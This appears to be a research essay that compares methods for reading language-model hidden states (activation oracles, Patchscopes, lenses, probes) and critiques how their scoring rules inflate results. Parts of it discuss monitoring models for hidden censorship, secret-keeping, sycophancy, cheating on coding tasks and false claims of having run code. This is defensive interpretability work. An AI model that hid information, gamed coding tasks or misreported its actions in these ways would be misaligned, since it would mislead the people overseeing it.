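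The oracle can also detect censorship without any hidden states. Jakkli and colleagues asked it whether Qwen was hiding information about three topics that the Chinese government censors. With Qwen's hidden states, the oracle detected the censorship in five of nine attempts. Without them, it succeeded in seven of nine, while an ordinary copy of Qwen that read the conversation as text succeeded in five. The oracle had already learned the facts in its own training, and its fine-tuning seems to have weakened the censorship it inherited from Qwen. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the post, recommends making this no-activation test standard.

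The oracle had one clear success. Jakkli and colleagues added a small amount of a "pirate" direction to the model's hidden states. At the lowest strength they describe, the model's text hardly changed, and a language model given that text detected nothing, but the oracle's output included the phrase "the mysteries of the sea". A probe could detect the direction too, but only if someone had thought to train one for pirates beforehand.

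### Better training, and the limit set by probes

Bauer and colleagues changed the oracle's training to make its answers less vague and less often made up. They blame part of the problem on the LatentQA dataset, whose questions ask about details of a complicated prompt. If the hidden states don't contain those details, the oracle can lower its training error only by guessing.

They made four changes:

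- For new question data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's chain of thought in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from its hidden states.
- In the training task where the oracle predicts nearby tokens, they replaced web text with text that the target model had generated itself.
- They took hidden states from five neighbouring layers (21 to 25) in place of one.
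- They doubled the strength of the injection, so that the inserted vector is twice as long as the placeholder's own state.

AObench was built to measure the effect. Its eleven tests include sycophancy, missing information, Taboo and number prediction, and its scores are adjusted for chance.

| Change to the original recipe | Gain on AObench |
|---|---|
| New question data only | 0.066 |
| Model's own text only | 0.030 |
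| Layer 22 in place of layer 18 | 0.025 |
| Five layers | 0.05 |
| All four changes | 0.191 (from 0.244 to 0.435) |

The score for avoiding invented content rose from 69% to 79%, then to 85% with the stronger injection. The score for specific answers rose from 0.08 to 0.21, which is still low. Bauer and colleagues call the improvements marginal in capability and substantial in ease of use. "Marginal" seems modest given the overall score, but a benchmark designed around the faults that the new training was meant to fix is likely to show a large gain.

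AObench compares training recipes for oracles. To compare oracles with linear probes, Bauer and colleagues instead trained oracles on narrow tasks from a collection of hard questions about chains of thought. The oracles consistently matched the probes but never significantly outperformed them. Bauer and colleagues give no scores for this finding, so it's impossible to tell how close the match was. It's also unclear how much data the probes had.

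An oracle trained on one task is in effect a very large nonlinear classifier, trained on the same labels as the probe but with many layers to process the state. If the answers required nonlinear processing, the oracle should have outperformed the probe, given enough examples. It didn't, which suggests that a linear map can already extract most of what the states contain about these questions, or that the training data were too limited to reveal the rest. If a researcher has one yes-or-no question and enough labels, the probe does the same job with a few thousand weights instead of several billion. The general oracle is more useful when there are no labels or when the question isn't known in advance.

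### Reading the transcript instead

A researcher who wants to know whether a model misbehaved often has the whole conversation and can ask another model to read it. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares this approach with an Activation Oracle on five yes-or-no tests. The tests cover sycophancy, wrong answers under pressure, cheating on coding tasks, false claims (for example, of having run code) and the influence of unrelated values on numerical estimates. All transcripts came from Qwen3.6-27B, and the scores use the probabilities of the two answers, so a general bias towards "No" doesn't affect them.

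| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Asking the model itself | 0.776 |
| Activation Oracle | 0.796 |
| A more capable model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| The same model after honesty training | 0.864 |
| The same model with a trained "observer" role | 0.907 |

The oracle scored 0.03 below the outside reader, but that difference is small, and one of the five tests has only 40 transcripts. The comparison again includes no linear probe, although the sycophancy test has 1,500 examples and would have suited one.

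The observer is the model under study, with extra training to answer questions about its own behaviour in the third person. It reads the conversation as text, but it shares the assistant's weights and so has access to the same computation. It doesn't need anyone to choose a layer or a token, whereas the oracle receives only the states that someone extracts and inserts. The two also had different training data, so the gap of 0.11 can't be due to access alone.

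To test whether shared weights matter, the researchers trained two larger models from other families on the observer's data. They scored only 0.684 and 0.647. The researchers take this as evidence for privileged access, but both scores are well below the outside reader's, which had no such training. The two models may already have been weak monitors, or the training may not have suited them. Comparing their scores before and after training would help show which explanation is right.

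For some questions, plain prompting may already be enough. In an informal check, Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to describe the film *Her* and found three errors among the 14 details it gave. The oracle flagged three statements as doubtful, two of them correctly. Picking three details at random would find at least two errors about 9% of the time, so this one example is weak evidence that the oracle can detect errors. Asking the model follow-up questions about its statements worked about as well, and Karvonen and colleagues decided not to pursue hallucination detection as a main test.

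## How scoring rules change the ranking

In the sycophancy test by Bauer and colleagues, the same oracle, reading the same hidden states, had an accuracy of 50% and an AUROC of 0.83. The two figures differ only in the rule for turning the oracle's outputs into a score. Most comparisons between readouts report results under a single rule, which often favours one of the readouts.

### Any-layer scoring

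Any-layer scoring, which counts an answer as correct if any target layer produces it, probably changes the ranking the most. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues used it on GPT-J, the Patchscope had 28 scored answers per hidden state, one for each target layer, while the linear probe had one.

The rule makes sense as a test of whether any target layer works, provided that the decoder rarely gives the right answer by luck. Suppose it does so with probability $p$ at each target layer, and the outputs are independent. One output is wrong with probability $1-p$, and all $n$ are wrong with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one correct output is therefore

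$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a scoring rule gives a decoder credit when at least one of its $n$ guesses is right, a decoder with a 5% chance of being right on each guess would score $1 - 0.95^{28} = 76\%$ with 28 independent guesses.

Real outputs aren't independent, because patching the same state into neighbouring layers tends to produce similar text. If all 28 outputs were the same, the score would stay at 5%. Differences between questions also lower the score. If the decoder has a 50% chance on one question in ten and no chance on the others, its average is still 5% per attempt, but it can never score above 10%. However, a decoder that gave a different answer at each layer could score above 76%, so the formula doesn't set an upper limit.

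In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li and colleagues measured the effect on PersonaQA-Shuffled, where each invented person has someone else's attributes. They had a chat model answer each question 32 times from the text alone, using a different random seed each time, to match the number of attempts their Patchscope had. They also gave the Patchscope hidden states from a model that had learned only the original facts, and scored its answers against the shuffled facts. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

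| Attribute | Text only, 1 attempt | Text only, 32 attempts | Patchscope, model without the facts | Patchscope, model with the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 2 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Food | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drink | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Music genre | 2 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Sport | 3 | 19 | 22 | 24 |
| Board game | 0 | 19 | 27 | 27 |
| Mean | 1.2 | 8.0 | 11.2 | 11.8 |

Extra attempts alone raised the text-only score from 3% to 19% on sport and from 0% to 19% on board games. If the sport attempts had been independent, a 3% chance per attempt would have given 62% after 32 attempts. About seven independent attempts would have given the actual 19%.

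The last two columns are the most informative because they use the same decoder and rule. Using a target model that had learned the facts raised the Patchscope's average by only 0.6 points, so almost all of the Patchscope's score on this dataset comes from guessing.

The same problem probably affects the attribute comparison on GPT-J, though more for some relations than others. Substance phase has only a few common answers, so a decoder that ignored the hidden state and guessed solid, liquid or gas at random in each output would almost certainly be right at least once in 28 attempts. The Patchscope scored 91.9% on this relation, with a standard deviation of only 1.7 points across source layers, compared with 5 to 19 points on the other eleven relations. Guessing would make the score vary little across layers, but the same would happen if every layer represented the phase equally well.

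Random guessing helps the Patchscope much less with the names of company CEOs, but the probe lacks labels for most of those names. Guessing tends to help the Patchscope most in the rows where the probe has all the labels it needs, so few rows allow a fair comparison. If the probe also got 28 guesses, it would score 100% on any relation with at most 28 labels, as long as the correct one was among them.

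On the six factual relations, the Patchscope's accuracy fell from 38% to 10% when Li and colleagues allowed it only one attempt. The drop doesn't isolate the effect of that rule, because the 38% is an average over source layers 1 to 15, while the 10% uses only layer 15. The single attempt also targeted the bottom of the decoder, which may be a poor place for a state from layer 15. A target layer chosen for its accuracy would probably score between the two figures.

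A fairer rule is to choose the target layer on one part of the data and report that layer's accuracy on the rest. Both groups had already run every combination of layers, so they could compute this score from their existing outputs.

### The chain-of-thought Patchscope

The most extreme use of the any-layer rule is an experiment on two-step questions. To complete "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script", a model has to identify Microsoft and then its CEO. Ghandeharioun and colleagues looked for questions where Vicuna 13B knows both facts separately, since it may still fail to combine them. Their method splits the question in two:

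1. Run the model on "the company that created Visual Basic Script" and store the hidden state at the last token, which may represent Microsoft.
2. Run it on "The current CEO of" and patch the stored state into the last token.
3. Generate 20 tokens and look for "Satya Nadella".

*Patchscopes* calls this method a chain-of-thought Patchscope and compares it with asking the question normally and with adding "Let's think step by step." before the question.

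| Method | Attempts per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 1 | 19.57% |
| "Let's think step by step." | 1 | 35.71% |
| Chain-of-thought Patchscope | 1,600 | 50% |

The Patchscope's answer counted as correct if any pair of source and target layers produced it. Vicuna 13B has 40 layers, which makes 1,600 pairs. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of 0.043% per attempt would give a score of 50%.

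The 20-token limit also disadvantages the step-by-step prompt. A model that follows the instruction can easily use up 20 tokens identifying the company before it names the CEO, whereas the Patchscope needs no tokens to identify the company.

The sample is also small. It includes only the 46 of 1,104 two-step questions for which Vicuna could answer both steps separately. With 46 questions, the 95% confidence interval around 50% runs from about 36% to 64%. In 33 of the 46, the first step goes from a food to its country, so many of the questions are similar.

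The step-by-step score of 35.71% isn't possible on 46 questions, because 16 correct answers would give 34.78% and 17 would give 36.96%. It matches 15 out of 42, 10 out of 28 and 5 out of 14, so it may leave out some questions. If it was 15 out of 42, the score on all 46 could be from 33% to 41%.

There is some evidence that the successes were not all lucky guesses. Most came from target layers 6 to 16, and on average patching worked better when the target layer was no higher than the source layer. Lucky guesses would have no obvious reason to follow this pattern. The success rate for the best single pair of layers, chosen on other questions, would show the size of the effect, but Ghandeharioun and colleagues don't state it in the text.

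*Patchscopes* describes the experiment as a proof of concept, not a competitor to chain-of-thought prompting. It also acknowledges that the Patchscope has an advantage, because the researchers knew how each question was built and so where to split it. The three percentages still appear side by side in the introduction, where they look like a ranking.

### Matching a string within 20 tokens

In the attribute experiments, an output counts as correct if the recorded answer appears anywhere in the first 20 generated tokens. Ghandeharioun and colleagues chose this limit to limit computation while leaving room for a full sentence, since a fluent continuation doesn't always begin with the answer.

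String matching can accept outputs that don't answer the question. The examples that Li and colleagues published show several ways for this to happen:

- Some outputs name more than one answer. For a text about a New Zealand coin, one Patchscope output mentioned the peso and then the US dollar. If the recorded answer were just "dollar", it would count as correct.
- Some mention the answer by accident. Asked which company developed a product, a Patchscope continued with "4 Pro is a Sony exclusive", which contains the right name but doesn't complete the sentence.
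- Some deny the answer. LIT once replied that a currency was the New Zealand dollar, "not the Forint". The same sentence would be a match for "Forint".
- A short answer can also occur inside a longer word. Li and colleagues found that this explained a Patchscope's only success with Ministral on the invented facts of PersonaQA-Fantasy.

Any-layer scoring makes such accidents more likely. With 28 outputs of 20 tokens each, it searches up to 560 tokens for every hidden state. For the chain-of-thought Patchscope, it searches up to 32,000 tokens per question. A probe outputs a single label, so it can't benefit from this extra text.

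String matching favours patching decoders over probes. The token limit penalises the long replies of chat models that answer from text, so it favours brief decoders such as LIT over text-only baselines.

One solution is to score only the first answer that each output gives, and to allow every method enough tokens to reach it. Another avoids generated text altogether. For each candidate answer $\omega$ with tokens $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_m$, one computes how probable the patched run makes it:

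$$s(\omega) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log P(\omega_j \mid T, h, \omega_{<j})$$

Here $T$ is the target prompt and $h$ is the patched state. The decoder's answer is the candidate with the highest score, so it chooses from the same list as the probe. This sum favours short and common answers, and subtracting the same sum computed on a run without the patched state helps correct for that. Using a shared list makes the comparison fairer but gives up the decoder's free-text output, which researchers who care about it would need to score separately.

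### Which examples count

Ghandeharioun and colleagues selected the facts that GPT-J could complete from text. They put the subject's real name into the target prompt, for example "The largest city in the United States", let GPT-J generate 20 tokens, and kept the fact if the right answer appeared.

Such a filter is reasonable because if GPT-J hasn't learned a fact, its hidden states probably don't contain it, and a readout shouldn't be penalized for failing to find it. But this filter is almost the same as the Patchscope's own test. It uses the same model, prompt and scoring rule, and differs only in having the name where the Patchscope has the patched state. The filter therefore guarantees that the second run can supply every answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the probe can.

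The filter removes every fact that GPT-J gets wrong when the name is typed into the target prompt, so this text-only baseline would score 100%. By comparison, the Patchscope scores 51.0% on currencies, so patching loses the answer about half the time, even with 28 attempts.

Checking the model's knowledge with a differently worded question would weaken the link between the filter and the test. Biran and colleagues also removed questions that a model could answer with part of the prompt missing. The 46 two-step questions were not filtered this way, so the Patchscope may have answered some of them without identifying the intermediate entity.

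### Averages over layers and the t-test

The attribute results are averages over all source layers, which can hide large differences between the methods. Suppose a decoder is right 80% of the time in the lower half of the network and 20% in the upper half, while a probe is right 50% of the time at every layer. Both average 50%, but the decoder leads by 30 points in the lower half and the probe leads by 30 points in the upper half.

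The range of layers can change which method scores best. Li and colleagues averaged over layers 1 to 15 of Llama's 32, partly to match earlier work and save computation. They also mention that the Patchscope scored worse over all the layers, so leaving out the upper half favours it.

Reporting each method at its best layer is better only if the researcher chooses that layer on separate data. With 39 examples, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 8 points. The highest of 28 independent estimates with that error would be about 16 points too high on average. Estimates for neighbouring layers are correlated, so the overestimate would be smaller, but it could still be larger than many of the differences between methods.

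The significance tests raise a related problem. For each relation, Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the difference in accuracy between the two methods at each layer and ran a paired t-test on these differences:

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d/\sqrt{m}}$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the mean difference, $s_d$ its standard deviation across layers and $m$ the number of layers. Their appendix refers to a 40-layer model, but GPT-J has 28 layers. The p-values they report fit $m = 27$, so the 40 is probably a mistake in the description and not in the calculation.

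Whatever the value of $m$, the test treats layers as independent observations. The accuracies at layers 14 and 15 come from the same examples and from nearly the same hidden states, so the second adds little information. A small p-value shows that the difference is consistent across layers for these examples, but not that it would hold for other countries, companies or substances.

Suppose the dataset has 30 substances, and at a typical layer the Patchscope is right on 28 and the probe on 22, which is close to the actual accuracies for substance phase. Suppose also that only the Patchscope is right on eight substances and only the probe on two. McNemar's test uses just these ten cases. A fair coin would split them 8 to 2 or more unevenly 11% of the time, so the difference wouldn't be significant. The test over layers, however, gave a p-value below 0.00001 for substance phase.

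For the six factual relations, Li and colleagues used McNemar's test, a better choice because it counts examples. Even this test overstates significance if several passages are about the same subject, because a readout that identifies the subject in one passage will probably identify it in the others.

The published statistics also contain an error. On star constellations, the Patchscope has the higher mean, but the t-value is −2.98, which would mean the probe did better. The error doesn't change the number of significant wins, because the p-value of 0.006 is above the threshold of 0.004 that Ghandeharioun and colleagues used to correct for twelve tests.

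### Prompts, learning rates and borrowed baselines

Trained decoders usually give one answer per question, so any-layer scoring isn't a concern. But their scores still depend on choices researchers make before the test.

For each secret-keeping task, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for the oracle and reported the result for the better one. They chose it on a separate set of validation prompts, so the choice shouldn't inflate the test score the way any-layer scoring does. Choosing the question still tunes the oracle somewhat to each task, but the lens and sparse-autoencoder baselines also used manually optimised procedures.

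The wording of a question can greatly affect accuracy. Li and colleagues tried four rewordings of each question on the six relations, using one pair of layers. Accuracy fell by an average of 4.4 points for LIT and 1.4 points for the Patchscope. The Patchscope's relative loss was about twice LIT's, because it was right only about 10% of the time with this pair. For the question of where a food comes from, one rewording lowered performance by as much as 60%. This must be a relative figure, since neither method scored above 30% with the original wording.

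Training settings can have a larger effect than the choice of method. An oracle trained only on system-prompt questions scored 91% on User Gender with the best learning rate and 65% with the second-best. On the same task, the fully trained oracle beat sparse autoencoders by only 10 points. A fair comparison therefore needs to state how many settings the researchers tried for each method and what data they used to choose between them.

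Other choices in the secret-keeping tests favour the baselines. On the Secret Side Constraint, the lens-based method submitted five candidate instructions, and only the best one counted. However, the oracle's answers on this task went through a clean-up step before grading, which could favour the oracle if the clean-up fills gaps in partial answers. Giving both methods the same number of candidates and the same clean-up would remove the problem, as would running the clean-up, as a control, on answers the oracle gave without hidden states.

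Karvonen and colleagues also took their baseline scores from the earlier study instead of rerunning those methods. This rules out a paired test, which requires knowing which questions each method got right. Copied scores also keep the faults of the original experiment, as happened with the GPT-J probe results that Pan and colleagues reused.

### Scoring a readout by editing the model

All the rules so far compare a readout's answer with a correct answer. Another approach is to test whether the feature that a readout identifies can change the model's behaviour. Lenses and linear probes both assign a direction $w$ to each token or label, and measure how strongly the hidden state points that way. In its simplest form, an edit adds a multiple of this direction to the state,

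$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

and lets the model continue. If $w$ is the direction for "coffee" and the model starts to write about coffee, the edit has succeeded.

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark based on this idea, which measures how often an edit succeeds and how coherent the text remains. Lenses did better than probes and sparse autoencoders on simple, concrete edits. But the edits often made the text less coherent, and prompting the model for the desired change worked better.

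This rule addresses a weakness of probes that accuracy can't detect, which is that a probe may rely on a feature the model never uses. But the rule also favors lenses, because it tests whether a word appears in the text, and the direction that a logit lens uses for a word is the one that raises the word's score at the output. The test is less suited to a probe for whether a sentence is true, because there is no single word to look for.

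The benchmark doesn't cover patching decoders, because their free-text answers don't provide a fixed direction to add to the hidden state. One could instead search for a change to the hidden state that makes a decoder give a different answer, then test whether the same change alters the original model's behaviour. If the decoder's answer changed from "Paris" to "Rome" but the model's behaviour didn't change, the decoder would probably be using something that the model doesn't.

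### A fairer protocol

The following protocol would avoid most of these problems when comparing a patching decoder, a lens and a probe on one relation, such as a country's currency.

1. Divide the subjects into a development set and a test set, and keep all passages about the same country together. For the probe, use relations in which several subjects share each answer, so that it has a label for every answer in the test. For one-to-one relations, replace it with a linear map that ends in the model's own output head.
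2. Use the development set to choose the source layer, the target layer and the wording of the prompt for the decoder. Choose the source layer and the strength of regularisation for the probe on the same data, and try a similar number of settings for each method.
3. Allow each method the same number of guesses on the test set. With one guess, this means the decoder's first answer and the top label of the probe. With five, it means five sampled answers and the top five labels.
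4. Give all methods the same list of possible answers for the main result, and report the decoder's free-text accuracy separately.
5. Run a text-only baseline with the same number of guesses, the same list of answers and enough tokens to finish.
6. Patch in random vectors of the same length as the real states to measure how often the decoder is right by luck. Random vectors may produce nonsense and make this rate look too low, so also patch in the state of another country with a different currency. The decoder should then name the other country's currency, and any remaining correct answers are guesses.
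7. Show accuracy for every source layer, in addition to the result for the chosen one.
8. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling subjects, not layers or passages, and base them on the difference between two methods on the same subjects.

The last step requires more data than most of these experiments had. If two methods disagree on 30% of subjects, a study needs about 230 subjects to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 percentage points.

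## Why a stronger decoder wins some tasks and not others

A patching decoder passes a hidden state through dozens of nonlinear layers, while a linear probe multiplies it by one matrix. Patching decoders clearly outperformed probes on some attributes of entities, but even trained decoders only matched them on yes-or-no questions. The extra layers do not make the decoder better at every task because the two readouts compute different functions of the state, and neither can reproduce everything the other does.

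### Usable information

How much a hidden state reveals about a label depends on the decoder reading it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with intercepted encrypted messages. In Shannon's information theory, an encrypted message carries as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. A reader with realistic computing power can get almost none of that information from the encrypted message.

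They therefore measure information relative to a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of functions that the reader may use. Each function $f$ takes a state $h$ and returns a probability distribution $f[h]$ over the possible labels $Y$. The uncertainty that remains after reading the state is the average loss of the best function in the family:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[h](y)\big]$$

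Usable information is the amount by which the state reduces this uncertainty:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h)$$

Here $\varnothing$ means the reader gets no state. The family $\mathcal{V}$ must include the option of ignoring the state, so usable information is never negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

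Processing can't increase Shannon information, but it can increase usable information, as decryption does. The layers of a language model can likewise increase the usable information about a property that the text already determines. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a state that encodes a label in a highly nonlinear form may have high total information about it but little that a simple decoder can use.

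Each readout corresponds to a different family, apart from the added option of ignoring the state:

- The logit lens is a single fixed function.
- The tuned lens chooses one affine map per layer, but its training target is the model's next-token distribution, so the label $Y$ plays no part in the choice.
- A linear probe can be any function of the form $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, and labelled examples determine which one.
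- A patching decoder has one function for each combination of target prompt and target layer. With one prompt and 28 layers, that makes 28 functions. Each is highly nonlinear and includes whatever facts the model's weights contain.
- A trained decoder comes from a much larger family, and fine-tuning picks the function, usually with other questions than the one in the test.

Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging a decoder's family of functions never increases the remaining uncertainty. If a patching decoder's family contained all linear probes, the decoder could never do worse than the best probe. But prompting can't make a language model compute an arbitrary weighted sum of the 4,096 entries in a state, and no single matrix can reproduce what 20 layers compute, so neither family contains the other. Fine-tuning a decoder on one task brings it much closer to covering the probe's functions,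 which fits the finding that such decoders do at least as well as probes.

The size of the family also determines how many examples a readout needs. The error in estimating usable information grows with the complexity of the family and typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of examples. A probe with thousands of weights per label and a few dozen examples may end up far from the best function in its family. An untrained decoder has no weights to fit, so it needs no training examples.

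### A state that encodes only "France"

Suppose a dataset contains 16 equally common countries, each with its own capital. Suppose also that the hidden state at a country's name identifies the country and nothing else, like a serial number. Without the hidden state, the uncertainty about the capital is $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits.

When a researcher patches the state for "France" into "The capital of x is", a kind of prompt that Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest, the model continues with "Paris". If the model gives the right capital a probability of 0.9 for every country, the remaining uncertainty is $-\log_2 0.9 = 0.15$ bits. The usable information is then 3.85 of the 4 bits, although the state contains nothing about Paris and the layers above the patch supply the capital.

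A linear probe can reach all 4 bits. Sixteen vectors with thousands of dimensions are almost always linearly independent, so some matrix maps each to the right capital. That matrix is in effect a table of capitals, and the probe still can't learn the capital of a country missing from its training data. Usable information doesn't reflect this difficulty, because its definition assumes the best function in the family, however many examples it takes to find.

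Both readouts therefore add the fact themselves, the decoder from pretraining and the probe from its labels, so a high score doesn't show where the fact was.

### What a correct answer can support

The answer "Paris" might support the claim that the state identifies the subject, that it holds the attribute, or that the model uses the attribute.

In the example, the answer shows only that the state identifies France. A description prompt tests this directly. A probe can test it too, if it is trained with countries as labels and tested on new passages about the same countries.

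The claim that the state holds the attribute requires something beyond the subject's identity. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, provide a way to measure this. They train one probe on a baseline $B$ alone and another on the baseline and the state together. The difference in their performance estimates

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, h)$$

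This differs from training a probe on each separately and subtracting the scores, which lowers the state's score for any baseline information it no longer contains. In RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, subtraction suggests that information about a word's part of speech fades in later layers. Using the word's input embedding as the baseline, Hewitt and colleagues found that only the information already available in the embedding fades, while the information added by context persists into deeper layers.

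For facts about countries, the baseline would be the embedding of the country's name. If a linear probe predicts the currencies of held-out countries better with the state than with the embedding alone, the model's layers have made the currency easier to extract. A verbal decoder can't show this with a fact it already knows, because it can answer from the name, as the text-only baseline did. The state can then barely improve its answers, whatever the state contains.

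The logit lens can also provide evidence for this claim, since it adds only the unembedding matrix. If "Paris" ranked first at "France" in a sentence that wasn't about to mention a capital, the state would very likely represent the capital. If "Paris" didn't rank first, that would be only weak evidence that the capital is missing, because the state could hold it in a form that the unembedding matrix can't read.

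To test whether the model uses the attribute, a researcher has to change the state and observe the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe two ways to do this with a probe. In amnesic probing, the researcher removes the part of the state that lies along the probe's direction $w$,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

and checks whether the model gets worse at a task that needs the property. The other method takes this part of the state from one input and puts it into another. If the part that encodes "euro" replaces the part that encodes "yen" and the model then answers "euro" for Japan, the model uses it.

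Both methods can mislead. The model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, so unchanged behaviour doesn't prove that the property is unused. The edit may also damage other information in the state. The Jacobian lens comes closer than the other lenses to testing whether the model uses a property, but only on average over many prompts.

### Control tasks for probes and for decoders

Before patching decoders existed, researchers debated how much a readout itself contributes to its results. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether an accurate probe shows that a state encodes a property or only that the probe has learned the task. Their control task for parts of speech randomly assigns each word one of 45 tags, which it keeps in every sentence. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.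 Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

They tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Its extra 0.1 points on the real tags may come from its greater capacity to memorise. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

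Selectivity can also be low because the random labels are easy to predict. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), probes for two properties of sentence structure had negative selectivity throughout the training of two Pythia models. The random labels depended only on the word, whose identity was easier to read from the state than the structure was.

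An untrained patching decoder would pass Hewitt and Liang's test even though the state in the example holds nothing about capitals. A probe can learn to match countries with shuffled capitals, but the decoder still outputs "Paris" for France, so its accuracy on the control task is close to zero and its selectivity is high. The test misses the decoder's contribution because it measures what a readout learns from labels, and that contribution comes from pretraining.

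Random weights, another common control, also cause problems when the decoder is a language model. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) used GPT-2 as its own probe by training a prefix of 200 vectors that made it output parts of speech.

| Reader | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Real tags, GPT-2 with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with a trained prefix | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 13.1% |
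| Logistic regression | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 38.8% |

GPT-2 is the worse decoder by selectivity but the better one by the random-weights control, because with random weights it scores barely above the 12.6% that comes from always guessing the most common tag. Li and colleagues trust the second result and conclude that prompting learns little by itself. But GPT-2 is both the decoder and the model under study, so randomising its weights also destroys the decoder, and the low score doesn't show how much an intact decoder contributes.

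A control for verbal decoders should keep the decoder, the question and the text the same, and change only whether the target model has the fact:

$$\text{selectivity}_{\text{decoder}} = \text{Acc}(\text{target has the fact}) - \text{Acc}(\text{target lacks the fact})$$

The Patchscope's selectivity was close to zero on the invented people in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*. The natural-language autoencoders did much better on the secret words that Torrielli and colleagues tested.

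*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies a similar principle to probes. The probes predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will lead to success. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. When testing a verbal decoder, the most important thing to hold constant is the text.

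A decoder may also name a word and then produce something associated with it. Blasi Núñez and colleagues checked for this in their analogies by decoding the state of one input word alone. They then recalculated the success rate using only the analogies where this never produced the expected answer, and the autoencoders still recovered the answer. The "Paris" example would fail such a check, since "France" alone is enough to produce "Paris".

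### How much should a readout add?

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2020) rejects the preference for simple probes. It defines probing as estimating the mutual information between a state and a label, so the best-performing probe gives the most accurate estimate, however complex it is. Under this definition, there is "no difference" between learning the task and finding the property in the state.

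This definition is awkward because a model computes its states from the sentence, so the states can't contain more information about a label than the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their experiments resemble the later text-only baselines. States from BERT, an early language model, yielded more information about parts of speech than the word's identity alone in only five of eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that probing may not be well grounded and that the field needs a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

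Hewitt and colleagues conclude instead that mutual information is the wrong quantity to estimate. They treat the choice of $\mathcal{V}$ as a hypothesis about how the model encodes a property. Voita and Titov offer another answer in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), where they count the bits needed to transmit the labels, including those needed to describe the probe. If a probe contains a table of capitals, the bits describing that table add to the total. The facts stored in a patching decoder would add nothing unless one also counted the bits needed to describe its weights.

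Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the computation after the patch "can augment the representation with additional information". Barez and colleagues favour readouts that add as little as possible. They distinguish between what a state encodes and what can be computed from it, and recommend simple probes unless there is a good reason to use a complex one. They cite a result by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently complex mapping can make even a randomly initialised network appear to implement a chosen algorithm.

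The argument that a state can't contain more information than the sentence applies only to a single fixed model. If several models read the same sentence, their states can differ in information that isn't in the sentence, such as which secret word each model is hiding. It therefore makes sense to look for a model's own knowledge in its states, even under Pimentel and colleagues' definition of probing.

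The best amount of computation also depends on whether the readout succeeds or fails. Success with a weak readout is better evidence that the state contains the information, because a weak readout could have added less of it than a strong one. To show that the information is missing, failure with a strong readout is better evidence, provided that the readout works on similar states known to contain the information. The source of the information may not matter for a monitor that only has to raise an alarm, as long as the alarms are accurate.

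It seems better to ask what a state can contribute to a particular question than to look for its one true meaning, because in normal use later tokens determine how the model uses the state. The same state for "France" may help to produce "Paris" after one question and "euro" after another. One could instead define a state's meaning as whatever the model itself would do with it, for example by blocking attention to all other tokens and running the state through the remaining layers. This needs no outside prompt or training data, but it gives only a next-token prediction.

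### Which features of a task predict the winner

The families explain most of the results by task, but converting a state into text also reduces accuracy. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) measures this loss on a version of Pythia-160M trained to make the words in its context easier to decode from its states. When a probe and a verbal decoder recovered the same share of those words, about 80% of the probe's words were correct, compared with 44% to 63% of the decoder's. The states evidently contained information that the decoder left out, though training a model for decodability may favour probes.

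A description can also be informative without answering the researcher's question. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment by Chalnev in which a decoder's descriptions identified the right state among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes were still better at classifying the same states. A description can contain the roughly 10 bits needed to pick one state out of 1,000 and still omit the information needed to determine a yes-or-no property, which is at most one bit.

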